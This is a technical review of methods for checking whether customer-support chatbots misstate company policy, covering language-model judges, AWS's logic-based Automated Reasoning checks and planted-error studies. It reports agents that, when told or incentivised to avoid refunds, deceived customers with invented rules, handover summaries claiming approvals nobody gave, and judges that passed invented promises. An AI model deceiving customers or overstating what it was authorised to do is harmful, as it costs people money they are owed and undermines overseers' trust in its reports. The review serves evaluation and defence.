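|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5% | 37.5% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.1% | 53.1% | 86.4% |

The low control rates don't show that ordinary support chatbots misstate policy in only 2% of conversations, because the agents had the right policy and record in front of them and the researchers had already removed cases that the agent misunderstood. A deployed chatbot can misstate policy because it retrieved the wrong page or misunderstood the case. The incentive results also need careful reading, because an instruction to avoid a refund by any means comes close to an order to deceive, and few companies would write one so bluntly. Still, many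 real prompts include instructions to retain customers or limit refunds, and a company can use this kind of test to find out whether its own wording has a similar effect.

Agents often misled customers by inventing or misstating a rule. GPT-5.1 sorted 4,000 false claims by method, allowing more than one method for each. False policy appeared in 82–96% of the claims in every domain except debt collection, where the figure was 48%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 told a customer whose $520 sofa never arrived that the bank couldn't open a dispute for non-delivery, although the customer was entitled to one. About three-quarters of the 4,000 claims came from agents told to deceive, and the sample includes cases where the customer was owed nothing. Agents with only an incentive used false policy less often, so the 82–96% range is probably too high for them.

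Simulated customers did not reliably catch false claims. For the 11 models that made false claims most often, distrustful customers caught about 72% of the false claims made under the incentive, and trusting customers caught 32%. The researchers set the simulated customers' levels of suspicion, so these percentages don't predict how real people would behave.

The benchmark also simplifies the judge's work. Each entitlement is either yes or no, whereas a real customer may be owed a partial refund or have a choice of remedies. The judge receives the correct entitlement with the transcript, so it never has to find the rule or apply it to the record. Its agreement with people therefore shows how well it compares statements with a known answer. A company's judge also has to work out the answer, so it may do worse. The judge may also be biased towards GPT-5.5, because OpenAI made both and judges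 can favour related models.

### Other judges of service conversations

Results from other judges vary widely with the question. Gao and colleagues compared ByteDance's judges with human experts on real customer-service dialogue. For policy compliance, scored from 1 to 5 on 200 samples, the rank correlation was 0.892, so the judge and the experts ranked the replies in nearly the same order. On 5,000 labelled samples, the judges identified business risks, including overcommitment, with 91.7% accuracy and hallucinations with 82.6%, even though the company had trained a model specifically to detect hallucinations. That model's training data included correct replies that an earlier version had wrongly flagged, which is a good use for the false alarms that reviewers find.

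High agreement on other aspects of a conversation is weak evidence that a judge can check policy claims. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports kappas of 0.88 for empathy and 0.82 for customer sentiment in Alibaba's support chats, but a judge can rate both without knowing the company's policy. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge that checks each of an agent's subgoals separately and takes a majority vote, but it counts ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the figures.

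Agreement was much weaker for a university policy chatbot. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three people and GPT-5.4 score the chatbot's answers to 43 questions, mostly about exam deferrals and related rules. Each answer was scored from 0 to 2 on both groundedness, meaning support in the knowledge base, and correctness. Farinas and colleagues describe the agreement between GPT-5.4 and the people as slight to moderate. GPT-5.4's correctness scores were about 0.2 points higher on average than the people's. The average groundedness scores differed by only 0.035 points, but scores for individual answers can differ even when the averages are close.

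The judge may have had trouble with correctness partly because it worked from the passages the chatbot had retrieved. Such passages can support a wrong answer, as the American returns page did for the Canadian customer. But the human raters also found correctness harder to score. Their kappas with one another averaged 0.87 for groundedness and 0.60 for correctness.

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, requires a minimum level of agreement among human raters before it trusts a judge's scores (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*). Software then revises the judge's prompt to bring its verdicts closer to the raters'. If two people who know the refund policy can't agree on whether a reply misstates it, the definition of a false claim or the policy itself needs work before anyone tunes a judge.

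## Translating the policy into logic

A language-model judge has to interpret the policy again each time it checks a claim. Another approach is to translate the policy into formal logic once, have people correct the translation, and let software calculate what follows from it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) explain and test the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Nearly all of them work for AWS, so the main evaluation comes from the seller.

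Before the chatbot goes live, a language model turns the policy into logical rules, which people inspect and test. Then several language models translate each of the chatbot's replies into logic, and a solver compares the result with the rules. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

### From policy text to rules

The translated policy, or policy model, consists of variables and rules. A variable is a fact that can differ from case to case. It can be true or false, a number, or one item from a fixed list. Three variables would cover the kettle shop's basic return period:

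| Variable | Type | Description |
|---|---|---|
| isMember | True or false | Whether the customer belongs to the loyalty scheme |
| daysSinceDelivery | Whole number | Complete days between delivery and the return request |
| canReturn | True or false | Whether the shop will accept the return |

A first attempt at a rule might be "if daysSinceDelivery ≤ 30, then canReturn". This is correct, but it implies nothing about day 45. If the chatbot tells a non-member on day 45 that the shop will take the kettle back, the solver can't prove the claim false. The rule has to cover refusals too:

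canReturn = (daysSinceDelivery ≤ 30) or (isMember and daysSinceDelivery ≤ 60)

The "=" means the two sides are always either both true or both false. Whoever approves the rule therefore has to know whether the policy's list of conditions is complete, just as they would for an ordinary corpus entry.

For a long document, the software splits the text into sections, and a language model translates each one. The software then merges variables that mean the same thing. A return rule that uses "delivery date" and an exception that uses "date received" can affect each other only if those two variables are merged.

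Each variable also needs a careful description, because models later rely on it to translate replies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. In its example, a variable holds an employee's length of service in months, and a description that tells the models to convert years into months works much better than "How long the employee has worked."

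People then review the result. The software warns about unused variables and contradictory rules, and shows each rule in both structured English and logic. Since February 2026, reviewers have also been able to trace rules back to the original text, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). Reviewers can write test questions and answers with the findings they expect, and the solver can generate test cases from the rules. If a reviewer disagrees with a generated case, the fault must be in the rules, because no reply had to be translated into logic.

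Translating a policy into logic several times can expose ambiguous text before a customer asks about it. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine several times, and used a solver to compare the versions. For twelve requirements, the translations differed in meaning. In their worked example, the translations of a temperature range differed on whether it included 33°C and 40°C. "Within 30 days" is similarly unclear about whether day 30 counts. A model then reworded the twelve requirements until the translations of each had the same meaning, but this doesn't show that the new wording is what the engineers meant.

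### From a reply to a finding

When the chatbot answers, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the policy model's variables. For the reply "Since you're a member, you can still return it on day 45," the premises are that isMember is true and daysSinceDelivery is 45, and the conclusion is that canReturn is true.

The solver compares the three translations by meaning, so "no more than 30" and "less than or equal to 30" count as the same. The confidence score for each pair of premises and conclusion is the share of translations that entail "if the premises hold, so does the conclusion" without ruling out the premises. By default, all three have to agree.

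The solver then tests the claim by searching for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the claim is valid. In the table, M stands for the policy model, P for the premises and C for the conclusion. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| Finding | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must be true | M ∧ P ⊨ C |
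| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | M ∧ P ⊭ C and M ∧ P ⊭ ¬C |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | M ⊨ ¬P |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree | Confidence below the threshold |
| No translations | The models can't express the text with the policy's variables | – |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long to process | – |

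*Valid* corresponds to *supported* and *invalid* to *contradicted*. *Impossible* needs its own finding because any conclusion follows from contradictory statements, so the solver could otherwise prove anything from premises that break the rules.

*Satisfiable* includes claims that depend on a missing fact, as well as claims that the policy does not address. Suppose the chatbot says "you can return it on day 45" and nobody has mentioned whether the customer is a member. Under the policy, the answer depends on membership, so the text that the models translate has to include the case record. When a claim is satisfiable, the solver gives one scenario in which it is true and one in which it is false. Bayless and colleagues also used these scenarios to help a model revise its answers.

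The solver assumes its premises are true, so it can miss a chatbot's factual errors. In an earlier example, an airline agent told a customer on 15 May that a booking from 12 May was less than 24 hours old. If the agent had said, "Since you booked within the last 24 hours, you can have a full refund," the models could have translated the false booking time as a premise. The refund would then follow, and the finding would be *valid*. Adding the real booking time to the input should change the finding to *impossible*, because the two times conflict.

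A valid finding also covers only the parts of a reply that the models translated. If the kettle shop's chatbot writes "You can return it within 30 days, and we'll send a courier," and the policy model has no variable for couriers, the check covers only the first half. AWS reports the untranslated half separately and advises companies to treat it as a warning. A company that looks only for the word "valid" could approve a reply that promises a courier service the shop doesn't offer.

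### The park-admission example

Bayless and colleagues illustrate the method with a made-up park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the admission fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $0.60, in blocks of five. Using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

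A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and a chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

| Step | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| After the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of the credits | – | $9.00 |
| Remainder paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
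| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The chatbot is wrong, because the senior can use 15 credits and get in with about six cents to spare. No other amount works, since 10 credits save too little and 20 would cover more than half the fee.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct. They calculated the $35.75 and dismissed credits because they reduce the discount, without working out what a visit with credits would cost. The solver searches for any combination of values that would make the answer false, so it doesn't rely on that kind of guess.

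The finding is *satisfiable*, not *invalid*, because the policy model treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor, and a visitor who buys none can't get in. But the senior asked whether a visit was possible, and it is, so most people would call the answer false. A company therefore can't assume that a satisfiable reply is only missing a detail.

The result also depends on how the tax rule was translated. If the 10% applied to the $38.125 fee instead of the visitor's spending, the total would be about $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The words "final expense" favour taxing the spending, but the solver would apply either reading exactly.

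### The comparison with other checkers

To test the method, Bayless and colleagues extended ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents. The answers often hold only under stated conditions. Their version has 349 valid answers and 173 others. They made most of the 173 by altering correct answers, so that 103 have the wrong conditions and 52 lack a necessary condition. Nobody reviewed the generated rules before this test. The published counts add up to three results per answer.

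| Checker | Wrong answers approved | Valid answers accepted | Share of approvals that were wrong | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, three translations agree | 2.5% | 15.6% | 7.4% | 99.2% |
| Logic, two of three agree | 4.0% | 20.3% | 9.0% | 98.7% |
| Logic, one translation | 4.2% | 31.7% | 6.2% | 98.6% |
| Three judges agree | 5.0% | 29.0% | 7.9% | 98.3% |
| One judge | 15.6% | 53.5% | 12.6% | 94.8% |
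| MiniCheck | 28.9% | 69.3% | 17.1% | 90.4% |
| RefChecker | 47.2% | 87.6% | 21.1% | 84.4% |

The strictest setting has the lowest rate of false approvals, half that of three judges who must all agree, but it also rejects 84% of the valid answers. Much of its advantage comes from approving fewer answers. When it does approve one, it is wrong about as often as the three judges, as shown in the third column of figures, which is calculated from the published counts. Requiring three translations to agree cut false approvals from 22 to 13, but it cut correct approvals by a larger proportion, from 332 to 163.

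Bayless and colleagues' headline measure is "soundness", which they define as:

soundness = 1 − (false approvals ÷ all answers tested)

The score is the share of all answers that the checker did not falsely approve, so a checker that rejects everything scores 100%. One that approved everything in this test would score 67%, because two-thirds of the answers were valid. The strictest setting's 99.2% reflects 13 false approvals in 1,566 results, not the share of approved answers that were correct.

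AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the published test, the only setting with a soundness above 99% detected 15.6% of the correct responses, and its ordinary accuracy was 42.7%. The advertised figure may come from a different test, so a buyer has reason to ask AWS which one.

A third of the answers in this test were wrong, whereas most replies from a working chatbot are probably correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are wrong and the checks have the same error rates as in the test. The logic check's strictest setting would approve about 149 replies, including one wrong one. Three agreeing judges would approve about 278, including two or three wrong ones. The choice then depends on whether avoiding one or two false approvals is worth leaving about 130 more replies for someone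 or something else to examine.

The judges in the table ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, so judges running on newer models might do considerably better. The logic check uses language models for its translations, so newer models could improve it too.

### The airline case study

Real policies are longer and messier than the documents in ConditionalQA. Bayless and colleagues therefore translated Ryanair's refund policy twice, once automatically and once with a person correcting the result. They tested both versions on 62 statements and question-answer pairs, 44 of them valid. Some of the 62 quoted the policy word for word, a language model wrote others, and three people wrote the rest.

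| Result | Without human review | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers accepted, of 44 | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong answers approved, of 18 | 2 | 0 |

These counts are more reliable than the paper's printed false-positive rate of 8.7%, since two out of 18 is 11%.

Human review nearly doubled the number of valid answers accepted, though the check still rejected 24. The drop in false approvals is much less certain. The check approved none of the 18 wrong answers, but the true rate of false approvals could still be as high as about 15%. Only about a third of the tests were held out, and the reviewer may have adjusted the rules to suit the others. If six of the held-out tests were wrong answers, approving none of them would still be consistent with a rate of nearly 40%.

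The review did uncover a serious fault in the rules. Near the start, the policy says that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated aren't entitled to a refund. Later it lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The automatic translation turned these into two separate rules:

1. If the flight operated and the passenger didn't travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
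2. If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

A test answer correctly stated that a passenger who had been denied boarding was due a refund. Both rules apply to that passenger, so the solver returned *impossible* and listed both rules. Adding "unless the airline denied boarding" to the first rule fixes this.

An entailment model that scores one passage at a time can miss such a conflict, as happened with the sale jacket. The solver checks both rules together and can't approve the answer until someone resolves the conflict. But it can catch the conflict only if the exception is in the policy model. If the translation had left out the rule about denied boarding, the solver would have labeled the correct answer *invalid* without showing that anything was missing.

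Other problems needed a decision from the airline. The policy says passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their flight leaves at least five hours late, but it doesn't say whether this includes passengers who flew anyway. It is also unclear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. Rewriting these sentences would help customers and judges as much as the solver.

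The review took several person-hours for this one policy. In a separate test, the software turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Reading each rule once, at a minute per rule, would take about 24 hours, not counting testing or later changes. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a limit of 50,000 characters per document, recommends a separate policy model for each subject, and lists English as the only supported language. A short, self-contained policy, such as refunds, would be a good place for a company to start.

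### Tests with newer models

Several studies from 2026 compare solvers with more recent language models, although none tests Amazon's product. Solvers help most when a rule requires calculation. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, had Claude Opus 4.7 translate policies into logic once. Other models then extracted only the facts of each case, and a solver worked out the answer. On 300 questions about airline baggage costs, three of four models got 94–100% right this way, compared with at most 38% when they read the policy and answered directly. A checker could compare the solver's answer with the fee a chatbot quoted.

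The same study shows how one bad translation can affect every answer. All four models scored exactly 31% on income tax, most likely because they shared a logic program. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations had gaps. The solver did not consistently help with workplace conduct rules, because the hard part was deciding whether behaviour broke a rule. Solvers are much better suited to conditions like "within 30 days" than to ones like "in reasonable condition".

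Translating the rules again for every question is riskier. In Dou, Brena and colleagues' *DeonticBench* (2026), models wrote a new logic program for each case. On hard baggage questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 38% when it answered directly, 19% when it wrote a program without examples, and 91% when it had worked examples to follow. On yes/no tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse with programs than without. Many of the programs ran normally but gave the wrong answer.

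*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) looked more directly at false approvals by asking five models whether clauses in confidentiality agreements entailed, contradicted or left open a given statement. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly, it wrongly called an open statement entailed in 20.3% of all examples. This fell to 3.9% when Claude translated the text into logic and a solver gave the verdict. Some of the drop may come from missing verdicts, because the solver's correct answers and listed errors add up to only about 87% of examples. With the solver, Claude's overall accuracy rose from 63.1% to 74.5%, but the other four models became less accurate.

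That study also helps explain why solvers reject so many good answers. Wang and colleagues relabelled existing examples by strict logic, and 71 that legal readers had considered entailed became open. One agreement covered information disclosed in any "way or form". Most people would conclude this includes speech, but a solver can't without a rule that speech is a form of disclosure. A support chatbot's correct replies depend on many such unstated assumptions.

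The best models now handle complicated exceptions better than they did early in 2026. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with several layers of "unless". In March, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on spacecraft crews, and it failed the other seven in all ten repeat runs. In April, under the same model name, it got 67 right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Simpson and colleagues' own solver scored 100% both times, but its rules also served as the answer key. Their company, Aethis, sells the solver. They argue that its main advantage is that its verdicts don't change when a vendor updates a model.

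*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) measured that stability on contract reviews at Fujitsu. A language model answers narrow true/false questions about a contract, and a solver applies the company's rules to the answers. The system gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 97% of 475 decisions. Its accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 76.1% for GPT-4.1 reading the original policy.

About half of that gain didn't require a solver. When Malik and colleagues added clearer versions of the rules to GPT-4.1's prompt, its accuracy rose to 84.4%. Bayless and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave their three judges the generated rules instead of the policy text. False approvals fell from 5.0% to 3.5%, though the judges also accepted fewer valid answers. A company could therefore translate its policy into explicit rules, have staff correct them, and give the corrected rules to an ordinary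 judge.

Translation remains the weakest step for anyone who uses a solver. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), co-written by AWS staff, Hou, Erata and colleagues trained a small model to translate general English sentences into logic. Its first attempt matched the reference translation 44% of the time, and for 45% of the sentences none of its ten attempts did. Comparing several translations can't help when all of them are wrong in the same way. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a stricter test that derives the possible logical readings of a sentence and certifies a translation only if it matches one of them. Even a certified translation of "within 30 days" might exclude day 30 when the shop meant to include it.

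## Misstatements that checkers miss

A false statement about policy can differ from the true rule by only a few words. Suppose the kettle shop gives customers 30 days from delivery to return something, and its chatbot tells a customer they have 30 days from opening the box. Most of the statement matches the policy, so a checker may well pass it. Researchers study such failures by planting errors in correct text and counting how many a checker catches, and the results depend heavily on the kind of error.

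### Eight kinds of subtle misstatement

The rules in this table are made up for the kettle shop.

| Kind | Policy | Chatbot | Why a checker tends to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | Return postage costs $6 | "Return postage costs $5" | One character differs |
| Shifted date or starting point | 30 days from delivery | "30 days from when you open the box" | The number matches, which can hide the different starting event |
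| Dropped condition | Kettles are refundable within 30 days if unopened | "Kettles are refundable within 30 days" | Every word of the claim appears in the rule |
| Missed exception | Customers have 30 days to return goods; another page excludes sale items | "You can return your sale jacket within 30 days" | The general rule seems to support the claim, and the search may not return the exception |
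| Widened scope | Loyalty members have 60 days | "Customers have 60 days" | Members are customers, so the claim reads like a paraphrase |
| "May" turned into "will" | The shop may refund postage on heavy items | "We'll refund the postage" | The topic and the outcome match, and only the certainty differs |
| Invented extra | Nothing about couriers | "You can return the kettle, and a courier will collect it" | Most of the reply is true, and no rule contradicts the rest |
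| Misleading omission | The shop refunds the price, but the customer pays for return postage | "Send it back and we'll refund the price" | Everything the chatbot said is true |

Several of these misstatements get past entailment models because they share most of their words with the rule. Padding can also help a false claim pass. Gharsallah and colleagues cite research in which adding empty sentences, such as "the document discusses", raised the scores from MiniCheck and a similar model. Support replies contain a lot of polite filler, which is another reason to check extracted claims instead of whole replies.

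A perfect entailment model with the right passages would catch the first six kinds and return *not addressed* for the courier, but it would still miss the omission. If the policy entails every sentence in a reply, it also entails the sentences that remain after one is deleted, so leaving out a warning can never make a passing reply fail.

An added condition can pass too. Suppose the shop doesn't ask for receipts, but its chatbot says, "You can return it within 30 days if you have the receipt." Strictly, this follows from the real rule, because all customers can return goods within 30 days, including those with receipts. But a customer who has lost the receipt will conclude that they can't return the kettle. The checker can find the error only if the extractor also writes down the implied claim, "The shop requires a receipt."

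### Promises added to refund replies

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A fixed script produced the clean runs by processing each case correctly. Software then planted one error in each copy of these runs, making 50 faulty runs for each of six kinds of error.

One kind of misstatement was an invented sentence added to the final reply, claiming that a replacement was on its way, that the agent had cancelled a linked subscription, that the customer had received a €10 voucher, or that a courier would collect the item the next morning. Nothing in the run supported any of these claims. The first three are mostly reports of actions, which a company can check against its log, while the fourth is a promise about the future.

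The main judge was qwen2.5:14b, a small model from 2024 with 14 billion parameters. Its input included every step the agent took as well as the reply. Under its prompt, a reply could assert only what the agent's observations supported, and unsupported claims were listed as a type of error. It caught the voucher sentence all 8 times but the other three sentences only once in 42 runs.

In 39 of the 41 misses, the judge discussed the reply in its written reasoning, and in at least 11 it mentioned the invented content and accepted it. In one run, it went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the false statement about the subscription with a stated confidence of 92%.

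The same judge caught all 200 errors in the agent's actions that left its reply unchanged, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. A company that tested the judge only on actions would not find out that it missed most invented promises.

Repeating the check didn't help. When Mohammadi ran the judge three times and took the majority vote, it caught 8 of the 50 invented sentences. In 32 of the 42 misses, none of the three runs had flagged anything. Checking each sentence of the reply separately might work better, but Mohammadi didn't test that.

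### Paired discrimination

The share of errors that a judge catches, called recall, can be misleading if the judge also flags correct replies. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the clean run it was made from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A score of 1 means that the judge flagged every faulty run and none of the originals. A score of 0 means that the planted errors made no difference to how often it flagged a run. These are the results for the invented sentences:

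| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean originals flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, checks every step | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| 14B model, sees only the request and reply | 50% | 34% | 0.16 |
| 14B model, checks every step | 18% | 0% | 0.18 |
| 14B model, majority of three runs | 16% | 0% | 0.16 |

Recall alone would rank the 8-billion-parameter judge first, although it flagged 397 of the 400 runs in the test and couldn't distinguish good replies from bad ones. Ranking by recall would also make the judge that was given only the reply look much better than the one that checked every step, although they were about equally able to detect the invented sentences.

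The reply-only judge could not detect errors that left the reply unchanged, even though it flagged many of the runs that contained them. When the agent skipped the eligibility check, for example, the customer received the same reply as in the clean run. In each of the four categories where the reply didn't change, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the clean originals equally often, so its paired discrimination was zero. After an update to the software that ran the model, the range fell to 20–26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

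The catch rates for invented promises come from small models and only four sentences. One sentence accounted for nearly all of the 14B judge's catches, so a different set of sentences could have produced a very different rate.

### Altered numbers and answers that contradict themselves

Stronger judges do much better when an error clearly contradicts the source. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.2 judge on assistants that answer questions about meetings. They used GPT-5.2 to plant one factual error in each of 239 answers that the judge had rated well. The judge then compared each altered answer with the meeting transcript and scored it from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness. An error counted as caught if either score was 3 or lower.

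| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong time or order of events | 12 of 12 |
| Wrong speaker | 93 of 95 |
| Reversed claim | 55 of 58 |
| Invented detail | 15 of 18 |
| Altered number | 44 of 56 |
| All | 219 of 239 (91.6%) |

The judge missed altered numbers most often. Many of these errors changed a single digit in an otherwise correct and well-organised answer.

All 20 missed answers received a 4, just above the cut-off. Khairy and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge detected a drop in quality. But an answer needed only a 4 on each score to enter the test, so some may have had the same scores before the error. Flagging every answer that scored 4 would have caught all 20, but it would also have flagged every correct answer with that score.

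A quality scale works poorly for checking policy claims, because one wrong digit barely lowers a long answer's score but can cost the customer a refund. A yes-or-no verdict on each claim avoids this problem. For numbers, ordinary software can also compare the figure in the claim with the one in the corpus entry.

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found another way that checkers can miss an error. They took questions with source passages and had a model change one fact wherever it appeared in the passages. In one example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed.

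The judges caught the planted error in 84.6% of 1,212 verdicts when an answer simply repeated it, but in only 66.7% of 132 verdicts when the answer gave both the false value and the true one. The second figure comes from 45 answers and has a 95% interval of 54.5% to 78.8%. A reviewer checked nine supposed misses and confirmed six, so the true catch rates may be slightly higher.

A support chatbot can easily state correctly that returns close after 30 days, then tell the customer that a return on day 45 is fine. A judge that reads the whole reply may find support for the first statement and never check the second. Extracting the two statements as separate claims makes the judge check each one.

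### Conditions, scope and hedges

The best measurements of dropped conditions and stronger wording come from work on scientific claims. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited sentences to claim more than the evidence justified, and counted only edits whose direction three people had confirmed. Seven judges then graded the original and edited versions. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits, such as changes to format or word order.

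| Edit | Comparable policy error | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "Some sale items" becomes "all sale items" | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring area | The rule for kettles is applied to toasters | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | "If unopened" disappears | 37.9% |
| One observation stated as a general fact | A one-off refund becomes standing practice | 35.8% |
| Wider population | "Members" becomes "customers" | 29.9% |
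| Intensifier added | "You qualify" becomes "you definitely qualify" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "May" becomes "will" | 21.0% |

The judges, most of them small or inexpensive models, were better at detecting when an edit broadened a claim than when it made the claim more certain. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of these edits, and Llama 4 Scout on only 9%. Harmless edits changed 3–8% of verdicts on average, so the judges were responding to the errors to some degree. The percentages may not apply to policy, where the rule itself contains the word "may" and a prompt can tell the judge to compare the rule with the claim.

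Bayless and colleagues' policy questions are closer to support work. Most of the wrong answers to those questions changed or left out conditions, and a single judge running on an early-2025 model approved 15.6% of the wrong answers.

Ordinary AI output also often overstates certainty. Khairy and colleagues sorted 1,049 failures by three meeting assistants. In 27%, the assistant turned vague wording into a confident claim, and in another 13% it reported a tentative discussion as a decision. Their planted errors included neither kind, so the 91.6% catch rate doesn't apply to these mistakes. The GPT-5.2 judge found the 1,049 failures, so it can catch some mistakes of these kinds, but this doesn't show what share it catches.

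An agent's summary of its own work can overstate what was approved. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined summaries that agents write when they hand over a task. In one set, readers confirmed nine cases where a summary claimed an approval that nobody had given. Eight either extended permission to delete one record to other records or described pending requests as approved. In the main test, readers confirmed invented approvals in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. The true rates may be higher, because readers checked only the summaries that software had flagged. A support desk may save such a summary to the case record, and a checker would then treat the false approval as fact.

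A judge's verdict can also depend on how the policy is worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a case in which a DeepSeek model judged an agent's conduct safe in three repeated runs, then judged the same conduct unsafe under a reworded policy with the same meaning. This is a single example about safety rules, but it suggests that a company should retest its judge even after edits that change only the policy's wording.

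People miss conditions too. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compared human answers about shops' privacy policies with a language model's. For one policy, the researchers recorded that customers had a right to have their data deleted. The model's answer identified a condition they had overlooked, which meant the policy gave no general right to deletion. When a checker disagrees with a human label, a second person should reread the policy before anyone counts the disagreement as the checker's mistake.

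### Omissions

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, planted flaws in contracts, including by removing important terms. On one collection of commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 92–96% of those with a planted omission, but its overall accuracy was only 48–50%. Together with its precision, these figures imply that it also flagged about 95% of the contracts without a planted omission, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether something was missing. The other three models, also from 2024 and 2025, were no more accurate than guessing.

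Finding a missing fact in a chat reply also differs from finding a missing term in a contract, because a reply is usually much shorter than the policy and has to leave most of it out. A judge that flagged every omission would be useless, so it should flag only missing facts that would change what this customer does or expects.

One way to test whether a reply is complete is to give each corpus entry a short list of facts that the reply must mention, and to record when each one applies. For the kettle shop's returns, the list might include what the customer pays for return postage and, if the goods have been opened, that the customer loses the refund. Software can use the case record to select the facts that apply, and a judge can then check for each one instead of answering a vague question about completeness. Somebody still has to know which facts customers need.

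A true statement of policy can also mislead when the chatbot leaves out what it has just done. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents for a simulated bank. In a typical case, a customer asked to withdraw from a credit agreement after the deadline, and the agent wrongly processed the withdrawal. When the customer then asked for an exception, the agent replied that the withdrawal period had expired. That reply was consistent with the policy and the dates, but it misled the customer about their own account. A checker can catch this only if it also reads the action log.

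The same study shows why required wording needs its own instructions. After a screening match, the bank's manual required agents to tell customers that a transfer was under standard processing. The judges often labelled this statement misleading. It may well mislead customers, but the fault lay with the manual, not the agent.

### Does a judge excuse its own model's errors?

Many companies would find it convenient to use the same model as chatbot and judge. Earlier research has found that models can prefer their own writing, but in much of that research the judge chose the better of two answers, which depends more on taste than checking a claim against a source does.

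Selvam and Ghosh tested whether models miss more errors in their own answers. All three of their models judged every answer, so they could compare each model's verdict on its own answer with the other two models' verdicts. Models caught planted errors in their own answers 0.5 percentage points less often than the other judges did, which is no measurable difference (95% interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more). GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 caught slightly fewer errors in their own answers than the other judges did, within the margin of error, while Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 6 points more.

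Selvam and Ghosh also found that when an answer avoided the planted error, the model that wrote it flagged it 4.3 points less often than the other judges did. They attribute this to their labels, which recorded only the planted error, although the judges were looking for any error. But a reviewer who examined 25 of the flags on such answers found that 22 identified a different, real mistake. If most of these flags are right, a model that raises fewer of them on its own answers may be missing more of its own mistakes.

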